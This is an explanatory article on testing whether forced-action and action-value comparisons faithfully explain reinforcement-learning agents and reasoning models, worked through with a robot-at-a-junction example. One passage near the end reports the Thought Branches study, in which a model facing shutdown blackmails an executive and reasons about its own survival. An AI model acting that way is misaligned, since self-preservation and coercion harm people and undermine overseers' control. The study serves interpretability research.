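# Whether action-value comparisons faithfully explain a reinforcement-learning policy, and how to test it

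## What an action-value comparison says, and three claims it is used to support

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training computer programs to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a building or a simulated motorway. Each action receives a numerical score, called the reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. Many agents now use a neural network to help choose actions, and nobody can read the reason for a choice directly from the network's weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply such reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 238 papers that fall directly within the field.

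One kind of explanation is common in that literature. A researcher takes a moment at which the agent chose some action, makes it take a different one, lets it carry on, and compares the average reward that follows. The resulting explanation is that the agent went right because going left leads to less reward on average. This is fairly easy to check as a claim about outcomes but much harder to check as a claim about why the agent went right, and the two readings are easy to confuse.

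### States, returns and action values

The usual model divides time into steps. At step $t$, the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, and the agent takes an *action* $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end.

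The *return* is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the sum of the rewards.

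Chance can enter through the environment or through the policy, so the same state may lead to different returns on different days. The theory therefore works with averages, written $\mathbb{E}$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{return from } s \text{ under } \pi\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{return from } s \text{ with } a \text{ first, then } \pi\big]$$

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and follows $\pi$ from the next step on. Their difference is the *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. A positive advantage means that taking $a$ first gives a higher average return than following $\pi$ from $s$.

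An action-value comparison is a subtraction, $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b)$, where $a$ is the action the agent took in state $s$ and $b$ is an alternative. The superscript $\pi$ means that $Q^\pi(s,b)$ is the expected return if the agent is forced to take $b$ and then follows its own policy, $\pi$. A better policy might earn more after the same action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a tool that forces a simulated car to take its second-best action, returns control to the car's policy for a few steps, and shows the actual and alternative paths side by side.

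### Agents that choose by value and agents that do not

Some agents really do choose by comparing action values. The classic method is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap each correction closes. A deep Q-network uses a neural network to make the estimates. After training, the agent takes whichever action has the largest estimate, so changing the estimates enough changes the action. Anderson and colleagues (2019) study agents of this type in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, and point out that a person can compare the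 numbers to see how much the agent prefers one action to another, but not which advantages and disadvantages account for the preference.

An actor-critic agent has two networks. The actor outputs actions, or their probabilities, directly. The critic estimates values, which the training procedure uses to adjust the actor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes several of the best-known algorithms, including PPO and SAC, as actor-critic methods. The critic usually goes unused after training. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models*, by Yang, Mishani and colleagues (2025), describes standard deployment as running the actor alone and, in effect, discarding the critic. They consider this a waste and propose a search method for robot arms in which the critic helps to rank candidate moves. The critic can therefore help choose actions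 after training, but only if the deployed system is built to use it.

Ordinarily, then, an actor-critic agent has no designated step that compares a value for left with a value for right. The actor may compute such a comparison while choosing an action, but its design does not guarantee this.

### A robot at a junction

For example, suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction and can go left or right. The left corridor is wet in 2% of episodes, and the robot can see whether it is. Going left gives a return of 10 when the corridor is dry and −90 when it is wet. Going right always gives 9. The trained policy goes left when the corridor is dry and right when it is wet.

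| Left corridor | Share of episodes | Return after forcing left | Return after forcing right | Policy's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 98% | 10 | 9 | Left |
| Wet | 2% | −90 | 9 | Right |

Left wins by 1 when the corridor is dry, and right wins by 99 when it is wet. Because this policy always takes the better action, the state value equals the larger return in each row. The advantage of the robot's own choice is therefore 0, and the advantage of the other action is −1 in the dry state and −99 in the wet one. (The rows have to stay apart, since an average over wet and dry states would blend two situations that call for different actions.)

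Suppose three robots all behave this way. Robot A estimates the return for each action and takes the action with the larger estimate. Robot B turns right if it detects the sheen of water on the floor and left otherwise, without computing any returns. Robot C turns right when it sees a yellow warning sign. In training, the sign always stood by wet floors and never by dry ones, so this rule worked perfectly.

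Anyone who forces actions at this junction will get the same table for all three. More runs won't help, and the definition of the action value shows why. Written out one step at a time, it becomes

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

The right-hand side contains the environment, which determines the reward and the next state, and $\pi$, the probability of each action in each state. It doesn't include how the robot arrives at those probabilities, so if the three robots behave alike in every state that can come up, including the states that follow a forced turn, their action values are equal.

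The condition about states that can come up matters here, because robot C drives left into the water if the sign is removed from a wet floor. A behavioural test that removes the sign can therefore distinguish the robots, but forcing turns while the water and the sign stay together cannot.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives a similar example. An autonomous vehicle turns right at a junction where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. One version of the vehicle relies on the direction alone. A second version turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance. Both turn right every time when the whole sign is visible. Beechey and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each vehicle's probability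 of turning right rises from 0.5 with no sign to 1 with the full sign. The direction gets all 0.5 of that rise in the first vehicle, while the direction and the distance get 0.25 each in the second.

The left and right routes from their junction are also equally long. If the return depends only on trip length, the difference in action value between the two turns is zero, so a difference in return cannot explain why the vehicle always turns right.

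### Consequence, decision and training claims

"It turned right because going left scores worse" can mean at least three things.

- **Consequence claim:** had the agent done $b$ instead of $a$, the return would have been lower on average.
- **Decision claim:** the policy picked $a$ because something in its computation rated $a$'s return above $b$'s.
- **Training claim:** the policy prefers $a$ because of particular rewards or experiences in its training.

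The consequence claim follows from the table. On a wet floor, turning left would have reduced the reward of any of the three robots by 99, and forcing the turn and counting the reward gives direct evidence of this.

The decision claim is true of robot A and false of robots B and C. The table gives no help in telling which robot is at the junction, because all three produce it with certainty:

$$P(\text{robot A} \mid \text{table}) = \frac{1 \times P(\text{robot A})}{1} = P(\text{robot A})$$

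The odds an investigator gave robot A beforehand stay the same afterwards. Good evidence for the decision claim has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the robot works inside.

That knowledge has to include what the choice depends on. Suppose robot B's engineers trained it with a critic, kept the critic on the robot's computer, and now run it at the wet junction. The critic correctly outputs −90 for left and 9 for right. The decision claim is still false, even though the robot now computes a higher value for right, because the steering doesn't use the critic and robot B would drive exactly the same without it.

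Robot B's reflex doesn't count as a rating of returns just because the robot learned to avoid the wet corridor. If any tendency to choose right counted as rating right's return higher, the decision claim would hold for every agent that ever turned right, and it would add nothing to the report that the agent turned right. The claim has content only if a rating of returns is one possible cause of the choice among others. Real networks will be messier than robots A, B and C, and an actor network may well contain some quantity that tracks expected return. We would have to examine the network to find out whether it does and whether the action depends on it.

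*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) uses Lipton's Difference Condition, a principle from the philosophy of explanation. Under this condition, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause that is present in the history of what happened and absent from the history of the alternative. The −90 at the junction would have resulted from a turn the robot did not take, so it is part of neither history. An *estimate* of −90 can be part of the history of a choice, as it is in robot A, and so can a −90 that the robot received months earlier in training.

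The training claim is that these robots learned from reward, got very low returns on wet floors, and turn right as a result. This may well be true, since a thousand training episodes would include about twenty with a wet corridor, and a robot can learn a lot from a few returns of −90. But the table records what each turn leads to now, in the building where someone ran the test, and not what the robot met in training. Engineers could have made robot B without any reward, by training it to copy a human driver's recorded choices, and the table would look the same. For robot C, "It learned from bad turns on wet floors" could be true and still leave out the yellow sign, which its operator would most want to know about.

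Published work makes several of these kinds of claim, not always saying which. Amitai and colleagues concede that showing an alternative path does not explicitly answer the "why" question, though a viewer may infer the agent's preferences from it. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It generates deviations from an agent's path in two simulated control tasks, shows that they do worse, and presents this as a "strong, clear explanation" of the behaviour. The experiments support only a consequence claim. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, an early proposal by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), likewise simulates where the agent's policy and a user's alternative would lead, and offers the result as an argument for why the agent behaves as it does.

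Other papers use the comparison to explain the decision itself. Reward decomposition splits each action value into parts, one for each kind of reward. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe it as exposing which parts of the reward function influenced a specific decision. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from a video game. The gopher part of the value is 0.396 higher for moving left than for moving left while firing, and the ground part is 0.047 lower. The paper concludes that the gopher influenced the agent's move. These differences support that conclusion only if the agent chooses the action with the largest total value. Amitai and colleagues, who also say that reward decomposition answers "why?", trained their cars as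 deep Q-networks, which are designed to choose actions this way.

Surveys disagree on what reward decomposition explains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) places it in the category for the learning process and the environment, near methods that look for influential training data. Saulières places it under the expected outcomes of an action. Rachum and colleagues list it as a way to explain a single action. They also repeat a warning from the wider literature that researchers routinely propose explanation methods without defining what the methods are meant to explain.

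### Faithful to what?

An explanation is *faithful* when it correctly describes what produced the choice. What it must get right depends on the claim it makes. A decision claim requires that the comparison exist in the agent's computation and that the choice depend on it. A training claim requires that the rewards or experiences it names caused the preference. A consequence claim requires only that the outcomes be as stated, so it can be accurate about robot C but becomes an unfaithful explanation if someone offers it as robot C's reason for turning.

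The term "faithful" is common in research on language-processing systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses it for how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes a faithful account of how a model decides from a correct argument for solving the task. For example, "Left would have returned 99 less" is a good argument for turning right on a wet floor, but it is not a faithful account of Robot B's decision, because Robot B turns right without using it.

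Jacovi and Goldberg also collected the assumptions behind other researchers' tests of faithfulness. One of these, the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions. Robots A, B and C break the assumption, at least on the states they meet. A method that correctly reported a value comparison in robot A and a yellow sign in robot C would fail the test, while the forced-action table would pass because it is identical for all three. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as a description of current practice and take no position on its merits, but it looks like a bad guide for agents like these.

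They think that a strictly faithful interpretation will probably never be found, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful. This approach suits reinforcement learning well. A robot might compare returns at familiar junctions and act without comparing them elsewhere, in which case the decision claim would be true of only some of its choices.

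*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls an interpretation plausible if it is convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The value explanation is very plausible because it is the reason a sensible person would give for the same turn. That makes it risky, because plausible but invalid rationalisations can raise people's trust in an agent without being based on how it decides, as Milani and colleagues warn.

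Whether an explanation is useful to people is also a separate question from whether it is faithful. Saulières argues that researchers should at least run a user study on any explanation method, and finds that only 55 of the 238 papers did. In a user study by Amitai and colleagues, participants had to work out which rewards mattered most to the simulated cars, and they did better with COViz and reward decomposition together than with either alone. This is good evidence that the displays help people. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why such a result does not establish faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, although none of the highlighting reflects how the system reached its answer.

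The junction table can be useful in the same way. A building manager can use it to look up how much a robot loses by taking a wrong turn on a wet floor, whichever robot she owns. But if she is thinking of moving the yellow signs, she also needs to know whether she owns robot C, and she can't learn that from the table.

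## How to measure the effect of a forced action

The junction table came with its numbers already filled in. For a real agent somebody has to measure them, and the usual procedure is short:

1. Save the state at the moment of the choice.
2. Make a copy of it for each action under comparison.
3. In each copy, force one action.
4. Hand control to a fixed continuation policy, normally the agent's own.
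5. Let the run finish and add up the reward.
6. Repeat, average the returns for each action, and subtract.

With enough repeats, the result approaches $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b)$. But the experimenter has to make choices at every step, so two careful people can get quite different numbers from the same agent.

### What to save, what to force and how far to run

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes a version of this procedure called "vine". It runs the policy, picks some of the states visited, and tries several actions from each. For the same number of samples, this gives much better advantage estimates than single uninterrupted runs. But the system must be able to return to any earlier state, which is easy in a simulator and rarely possible with a physical robot.

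The saved state has to include the agent's memory, such as the conversation so far if the agent is a language model. It also fixes facts that the agent can't see. In a card game, it fixes the opponent's hand, so the rollouts measure what each play would earn against that particular hand, which the player didn't know when choosing. To estimate each play's value given only what the player knew, the experimenter has to redraw the hidden cards for each rollout.

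The next step is to choose which alternative action to force. Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action for COViz because they assume it is the agent's most likely alternative, though the tool could also use the worst action or one that the user picks. This choice largely determines the size of the measured effect. If an agent always takes the action with the highest true value, the second-best action gives the smallest gap and the worst gives the largest. A decision can therefore look critical only because the experimenter compared it with a very bad action.

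The measured effect also depends on the continuation policy, which chooses the actions after the forced one, since a better policy might recover from the same forced turn. If the question is about this robot, its own policy has to choose those later actions, with the same settings it uses in deployment.

The experimenter must also choose how many steps to follow after the forced action. Amitai and colleagues show seven, explaining that fewer may not reveal the difference, while more let later states influence the picture. That is reasonable for a display, but seven steps are very few for measuring a return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they carry about 7% of the total discount weight.

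Stopping runs early can also bias the comparison towards one action. Suppose the delivery robot earns its whole return on arrival, and left is the quicker route. If the experimenter stops both runs when only the left-hand one has arrived, the measured returns in the dry corridor are 10 for left and 0 for right, a gap of 10 when the true gap is 1. The experimenter can instead run every branch to its end or add a learned estimate of the remaining return, although errors in that estimate will affect the result.

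### How many rollouts, and whether to share the luck

If chance affects the return, one rollout per action won't do. With $n$ pairs of rollouts, the estimated gap is the average of $G^a - G^b$, and its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G^a) + \mathrm{Var}(G^b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G^a, G^b)}{n}$$

With independent random seeds, the covariance between the two branches' returns is zero, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. If both branches get the same random events, their returns tend to rise and fall together, and the covariance term removes much of the noise.

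Suppose both of the robot's routes end at a lift with an unpredictable wait. The average returns in the dry corridor stay at 10 and 9, but each now has a standard deviation of 5. With independent seeds, one difference has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50, and it takes 800 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.25, a quarter of the true gap. If the two branches share the lift's timing well enough for a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 5 and 80 pairs are enough. (Rare disasters need many more rollouts, however the seeds are set.)

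This technique is called common random numbers, and the vine procedure uses it. *Complexity of Zeroth- and First-order Stochastic Trust-Region Algorithms* (2024) notes that using common random numbers takes some effort and requires control over the simulator's streams of random numbers. Reusing one seed may fail because, if the left-hand run meets one more pedestrian than the right-hand run, every later random number shifts by one place and the lift's timing no longer matches. Giving the lift and the pedestrians separate streams avoids this.

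### Why one short step can show almost nothing

The junction table treats a turn as a single action. Suppose the robot's software instead picks a steering command ten times a second. An experimenter at the wet junction forces "left" for one command, and the robot drifts a few centimetres before it regains control. It then steers right and earns close to 9. The measured loss is now almost zero instead of 99, even though the left corridor is just as bad as before.

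Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, explained the problem in a technical report for the US Air Force. One poor control action on a single time step rarely changes the total reward of a whole trajectory by much, so the action values in a given state come out nearly equal. His test problem has a controller that pushes a point $x$ towards zero with a push of size $u$, and pays a cost for both distance and effort. The best achievable action value is

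$$Q^*(x,u) = -(k_2 + \Delta t\, k_1^2 k_3)\,x^2 - 2\Delta t\, k_1 k_3\, x u - \Delta t\, k_3\, u^2$$

where the $k$'s are positive and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. Every term that contains $u$ also contains $\Delta t$. As the steps get shorter, the action drops out of the formula and only the state is left.

As a result, Q-learning takes longer to learn when the time step is shorter. It needed 1,003 steps to find the right policy with a time step of 0.01 seconds, and 96,764 with a time step of 0.0001 seconds. Baird's method, which stores the advantage divided by the length of the time step, needed 216 in both cases.

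Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved the result for a broad class of smooth systems. Let $F(s,a)$ be the velocity at which action $a$ moves the state. After a step of length $\delta t$, the new state is about $s + F(s,a)\,\delta t$, and

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\, V^\pi(s')$$

Since $s'$ lies close to $s$, its value lies close to $V^\pi(s)$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ differs from $V^\pi(s)$ only by an amount proportional to $\delta t$. Writing this out for two actions and subtracting gives

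$$Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b) \approx \delta t\,\Big[r(s,a) - r(s,b) + \nabla V^\pi(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a) - F(s,b)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term hardly depends on the step length, so halving the step roughly halves the gap between the two action values. In continuous time, the gap is zero for every pair of actions. However, Tallec and colleagues show that the advantage divided by $\delta t$ converges to a limit that still carries information about which actions are better.

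The size of a one-step effect therefore depends partly on how often the agent acts. Two laboratories that test the same robot at 10 and at 50 commands a second will report effects that differ by a factor of about five. The smaller effect is also harder to detect. With independent seeds, the noise in the return stays the same while the effect shrinks, so an agent that acts ten times as often needs about a hundred times as many rollouts. Measuring something other than the average return doesn't avoid the problem. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) proved in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the whole distribution of returns after a forced action converges to the policy's ordinary distribution as decisions become more frequent, though different statistics converge at different rates.

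The proof by Tallec and colleagues assumes that the state value changes smoothly. It may not do so at the edge of the water, where a single command could still cause the full loss of 99. One-step forcing along the whole approach would then show almost no effect until the last moment at which the robot can still turn away.

### Forcing for longer

The obvious fix is to hold the alternative for $k$ steps before handing back control, and measure

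$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V^\pi(s_{t+k})\big]$$

Forcing "left" for two seconds at the wet junction puts the robot in the water and restores the −90. Fixing the duration in seconds also makes results comparable between fast and slow clocks. But the test now measures the value of a block of twenty commands instead of $Q^\pi(s,b)$, and a policy that picks one command at a time never had to choose between blocks. Even robot A, which does compare returns, may contain no number that corresponds to the block's value.

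van der Waa and colleagues go further and turn the user's alternative into a whole policy. In their example an agent crosses a grid with traps and a monster, and a user asks why it went up and then right instead of going right until it hit a wall and then up. That question describes a route, so forcing one move wouldn't answer it. They train a second value function, $Q_I$, that rewards the moves the user asked about, and add it to the agent's own:

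$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The alternative policy selects actions from $Q_f$ in the agent's usual way. The rewards that define $Q_I$ are multiplied by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the starting state. This factor is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and about 0.0001 at $3\sigma$, so the simulated agent follows the user's suggestion at first and then gradually returns to its original policy.

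This method answers the user's question much better than a single forced move, but it requires more settings. The experimenter chooses how far the suggestion reaches, how strongly it outweighs the agent's preferences and how heavily it discounts later rewards, and each choice can change the simulated consequences. The alternative policy may also depart from the user's route if that earns more in the long run. The method works by adding to existing action values, so it can't be applied directly to an actor that has none.

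In a pilot survey of 82 people, van der Waa and colleagues found that participants preferred explanations of policies to explanations of single actions. They point out that single-action explanations may have seemed trivial because the grid was so simple that the best move was usually obvious.

### Forced actions in tool-using language models

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure on a large scale to language models that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. It used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment that tracks what the agent has changed. At each decision point, the agent could take up to four kinds of action: ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one.

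They copied the environment, restricted the agent to one kind of action for one turn, then lifted the restriction and let the same agent finish the task. Each run scored 1 for success, minus a deduction for the interaction and a penalty if the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorisation. They forced every legal action, so they didn't have to choose which alternative to test. This produced 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points, which they used to train a controller that selects the kind of action the agent should take.

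Each outcome came from a single rollout at temperature zero, the setting at which a language model always picks its most probable next word. Repeats can still differ, because the software that runs the model introduces some variation. Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling in three runs that differed only in the random seed, and the best action changed at 345 (48%) of the 725 decision points the runs had in common. At those points, an explanation such as "it should have asked, because asking scores higher" would depend on which run produced the scores.

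The 48% doesn't measure how much the changes matter. Some may be between actions with almost equal scores, where the order makes little difference. But the single best action to use everywhere was the same in all three runs, and the controller's small average advantage over it stayed positive (0.0092, 0.0101 and 0.0131). The labels seem much more trustworthy in aggregate than individually, which is a problem for explaining a particular decision.

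Liu and colleagues also give an example of how a single rollout can mislead even if the measurement is perfect. Suppose action $a$ beats action $b$ by 0.9 with probability 0.11 and loses by 0.1 with probability 0.89. On average $a$ is better by 0.01, yet one pair of rollouts will favour $b$ 89% of the time. They derive a bound on how far the estimated gaps can stray after $m$ independent repeats. For $K$ actions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every gap is within

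$$\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(2K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{m}}$$

of its true value, where $\nu$ measures the noise. If the differences lie between −1 and 1, then $\nu$ is at most 1, and getting all the gaps among four actions to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 1,235 rollouts of each action. This is a worst case and real noise will often be milder, but it is a long way from one.

Limiting the forced action to one turn was also a problem. An agent forced to ask a needless question can continue the task afterwards, which shrinks the measured difference. Liu and colleagues state that their labels give the effect of one intervention under this policy, not the value of committing to an action for a whole episode. When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.0707. When it handed control back after proposing the same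 action three times in a row, the score rose by 0.0344. Other weaknesses of the controller may have contributed, but the labels measured only one override followed by the agent's normal behaviour, whereas the first controller kept overriding the agent.

Their second benchmark, τ²-bench, went wrong because they cut each branch off after a fixed number of turns to save computing time. The benchmark's grader returns zero unless the agent or the user ended the conversation, so every truncated branch scored zero, however well it was going. Handing the task over to a human was the only action that could score above zero, because it ends the conversation by itself. The controllers trained on these labels chose it at all 6,771 test decisions.

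Liu and colleagues found that their own cut-off had made always giving up look best on average, so they drew no conclusion about the controller. They also refused to mark the truncated branches as if the agent had chosen to stop, because the grader would then have accepted a false record. In their view, the honest fix is either to run each branch to its natural end or to grade the unfinished work directly and report it as partial credit.

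### Resampling a line of reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test that reasoning in much the same way. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next sentence, and the episode ends with an answer. The state is easy to copy because it is only text.

A forced turn comes after the robot's decision and shows what the turn leads to, whereas a forced sentence comes before the model's final answer, and the model reads it while working towards that answer. If changing the sentence changes the answer, then the sentence helped produce the answer, though the test still doesn't explain why the model wrote the sentence.

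In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote to hard mathematics problems. For each sentence in a solution, they ran the model 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They then compared the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The divergence is never negative, so it shows how much a sentence changed the answers but not whether it improved them.

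The measured effect of a sentence depends on how far the model runs after it. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. When they let it finish its reasoning, plans and changes of mind had a larger effect than calculations. An early plan may determine which calculations follow, but that effect won't show if the model has to answer before doing them.

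The rewritten sentence is also quite likely to mean the same as the original. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage, with a reward of 1 if the model reaches the same final answer as before. Suppose the model writes step $a$ with probability $p$. The state value is then a weighted average of what happens with and without the step, and the advantage works out as

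$$A(s,a) = (1-p)\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,\text{anything else})\big]$$

If the model writes a step 90% of the time and the step raises the chance of its answer by 0.5, the step's advantage is only 0.05. For the same reason, the robot's own choice had an advantage of 0 at the wet junction even though the gap between the turns was 99. Bogdan and colleagues address this by keeping only replacements whose meaning differs enough from the original, but this may leave few of the 100 runs when the original sentence is nearly certain.

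Du and colleagues report two self-checking steps from one geometry solution that look about equally important on the page. One had no effect, and the other exposed a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. With their 50 rollouts per step, smaller effects than this can be hard to distinguish from noise. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is about 0.1 when the probabilities are near one half. Testing 300 steps separately at the usual 5% level would flag about 15 steps even if none mattered. Du and colleagues instead look for lasting jumps in the whole sequence of estimates, which combines evidence from the rollouts of neighbouring steps.

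*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling noise by changing the prompt while keeping the response fixed. It compares the probabilities the model gives to each word of that response under the different prompts. This can show where in the response a prompt change has an effect, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives each answer.

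Reasoning models also undo interventions, much as the robot steers back. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports an experiment that altered one reasoning step at a time, such as by deleting or paraphrasing it, and left the rest in place. The different alterations had very similar results, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since the model could still get the answer from the other steps.

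In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to keep an idea out of a model's reasoning. In their test scenario, a model working as an office assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and finds compromising information about the executive responsible. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning sometimes includes remarks about their own survival. After removing a sentence, the researchers resampled whenever the same idea came back later. Remarks about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Plans to use the information were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects.

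The result on self-preservation is more convincing than the result on plans. To measure the effect of a plan, Macar and colleagues keep only the runs in which the plan never reappears. Runs that never mention a blackmail plan probably would not have ended in blackmail anyway, so part of the large effect may come from this selection.

They also tested inserting text the model wouldn't write. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had effects close to zero on average. When they instead sampled many continuations from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some types of sentence blackmail stopped entirely. The sentences from other sources often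 fitted the context poorly, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them in what it wrote next.

This difference must come from the sentence's wording and how well it fits the surrounding text, not from who wrote it. An ordinary language model processes only the text it is given, so the same words in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote them. A weak effect from a sentence the model didn't write is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea it expresses influences the model. This is a concern for audits such as *Project Ariadne* (2026), which replaces a step in an agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it and re-runs the agent from there. If the answer stays the same, it may never have depended on the reasoning, or the agent may have corrected a sentence that made no sense.

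The forced left turn on a wet floor has a similar weakness. None of the three trained robots ever goes that way unless forced, so part of the −90 could come from the policy driving poorly in a place it no longer visits.

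## Averaging over states, and the influence of rare ones

The comparisons so far have mostly concerned a single decision. People explaining a policy usually want to know something broader, such as whether left or right works better for this robot in general, so they average over many episodes. At the robot's junction, the turn it rarely takes does better in that average, but the other turn does better in an average taken from the robot's ordinary records.

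### One average for two kinds of floor

Suppose an experimenter forces left in every episode, whatever the floor is like, and then forces right in every episode. The average returns are

$$\text{left: } 0.98\times 10 + 0.02\times(-90) = 8.0 \qquad \text{right: } 0.98\times 9 + 0.02\times 9 = 9.0$$

The average for right is higher by 1, so "right is better" is true of the averages. Yet the policy correctly goes left in 98% of episodes. Its average return is $0.98\times 10 + 0.02\times 9 = 9.98$, which is higher than the average for either action.

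The forced averages would settle the matter for a robot that had to make the same turn every time without looking at the floor. This robot does look, and looking is worth the difference between 9.98 and 9.0. In general,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where $P(s)$ is the share of episodes in which state $s$ comes up. The left-hand side picks the best action separately in each state, while the right-hand side picks one action for all of them.

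Wet floors determine the result of the forced comparison even though they are rare. Dry floors contribute 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 in favour of left, and wet floors contribute 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 in favour of right. If 1% of floors were wet, the two turns would tie. Below 1%, left would have the higher average, although the robot would still make the same choice on every floor. The average therefore depends on the building's cleaning schedule as well as on the robot.

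Liu and colleagues found something similar in their tool-using agents. A rule of always asking the user a question scored 0.1648 below the best fixed action, so asking looks like a poor choice on average. But their trained controller almost never asked, and 44.8% of its shortfall against the best action at each decision point came from points where asking was best. (Each score came from one rollout, so some of those "best" actions were probably just lucky.)

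### Averages from ordinary records

Now suppose an analyst averages the returns in the robot's ordinary logs, where nobody forced its actions. The robot went left only on dry floors, so left averages 10. It went right only on wet floors, so right averages 9. Left's average is higher by 1 in the logs, whereas right's was higher by 1 when the actions were forced.

The two methods weight the states differently:

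$$\text{logged average} = \sum_s P(s\mid a)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad \text{forced average} = \sum_s P(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Every logged left turn happened on a dry floor, so the −90 gets no weight. It is missing from the logs because the robot avoided it.

Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* defines it as a distortion that arises when the reason for a treatment is the true cause of the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe at a late stage of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks. At the junction, the indication is a wet floor, which is the robot's reason for turning right.

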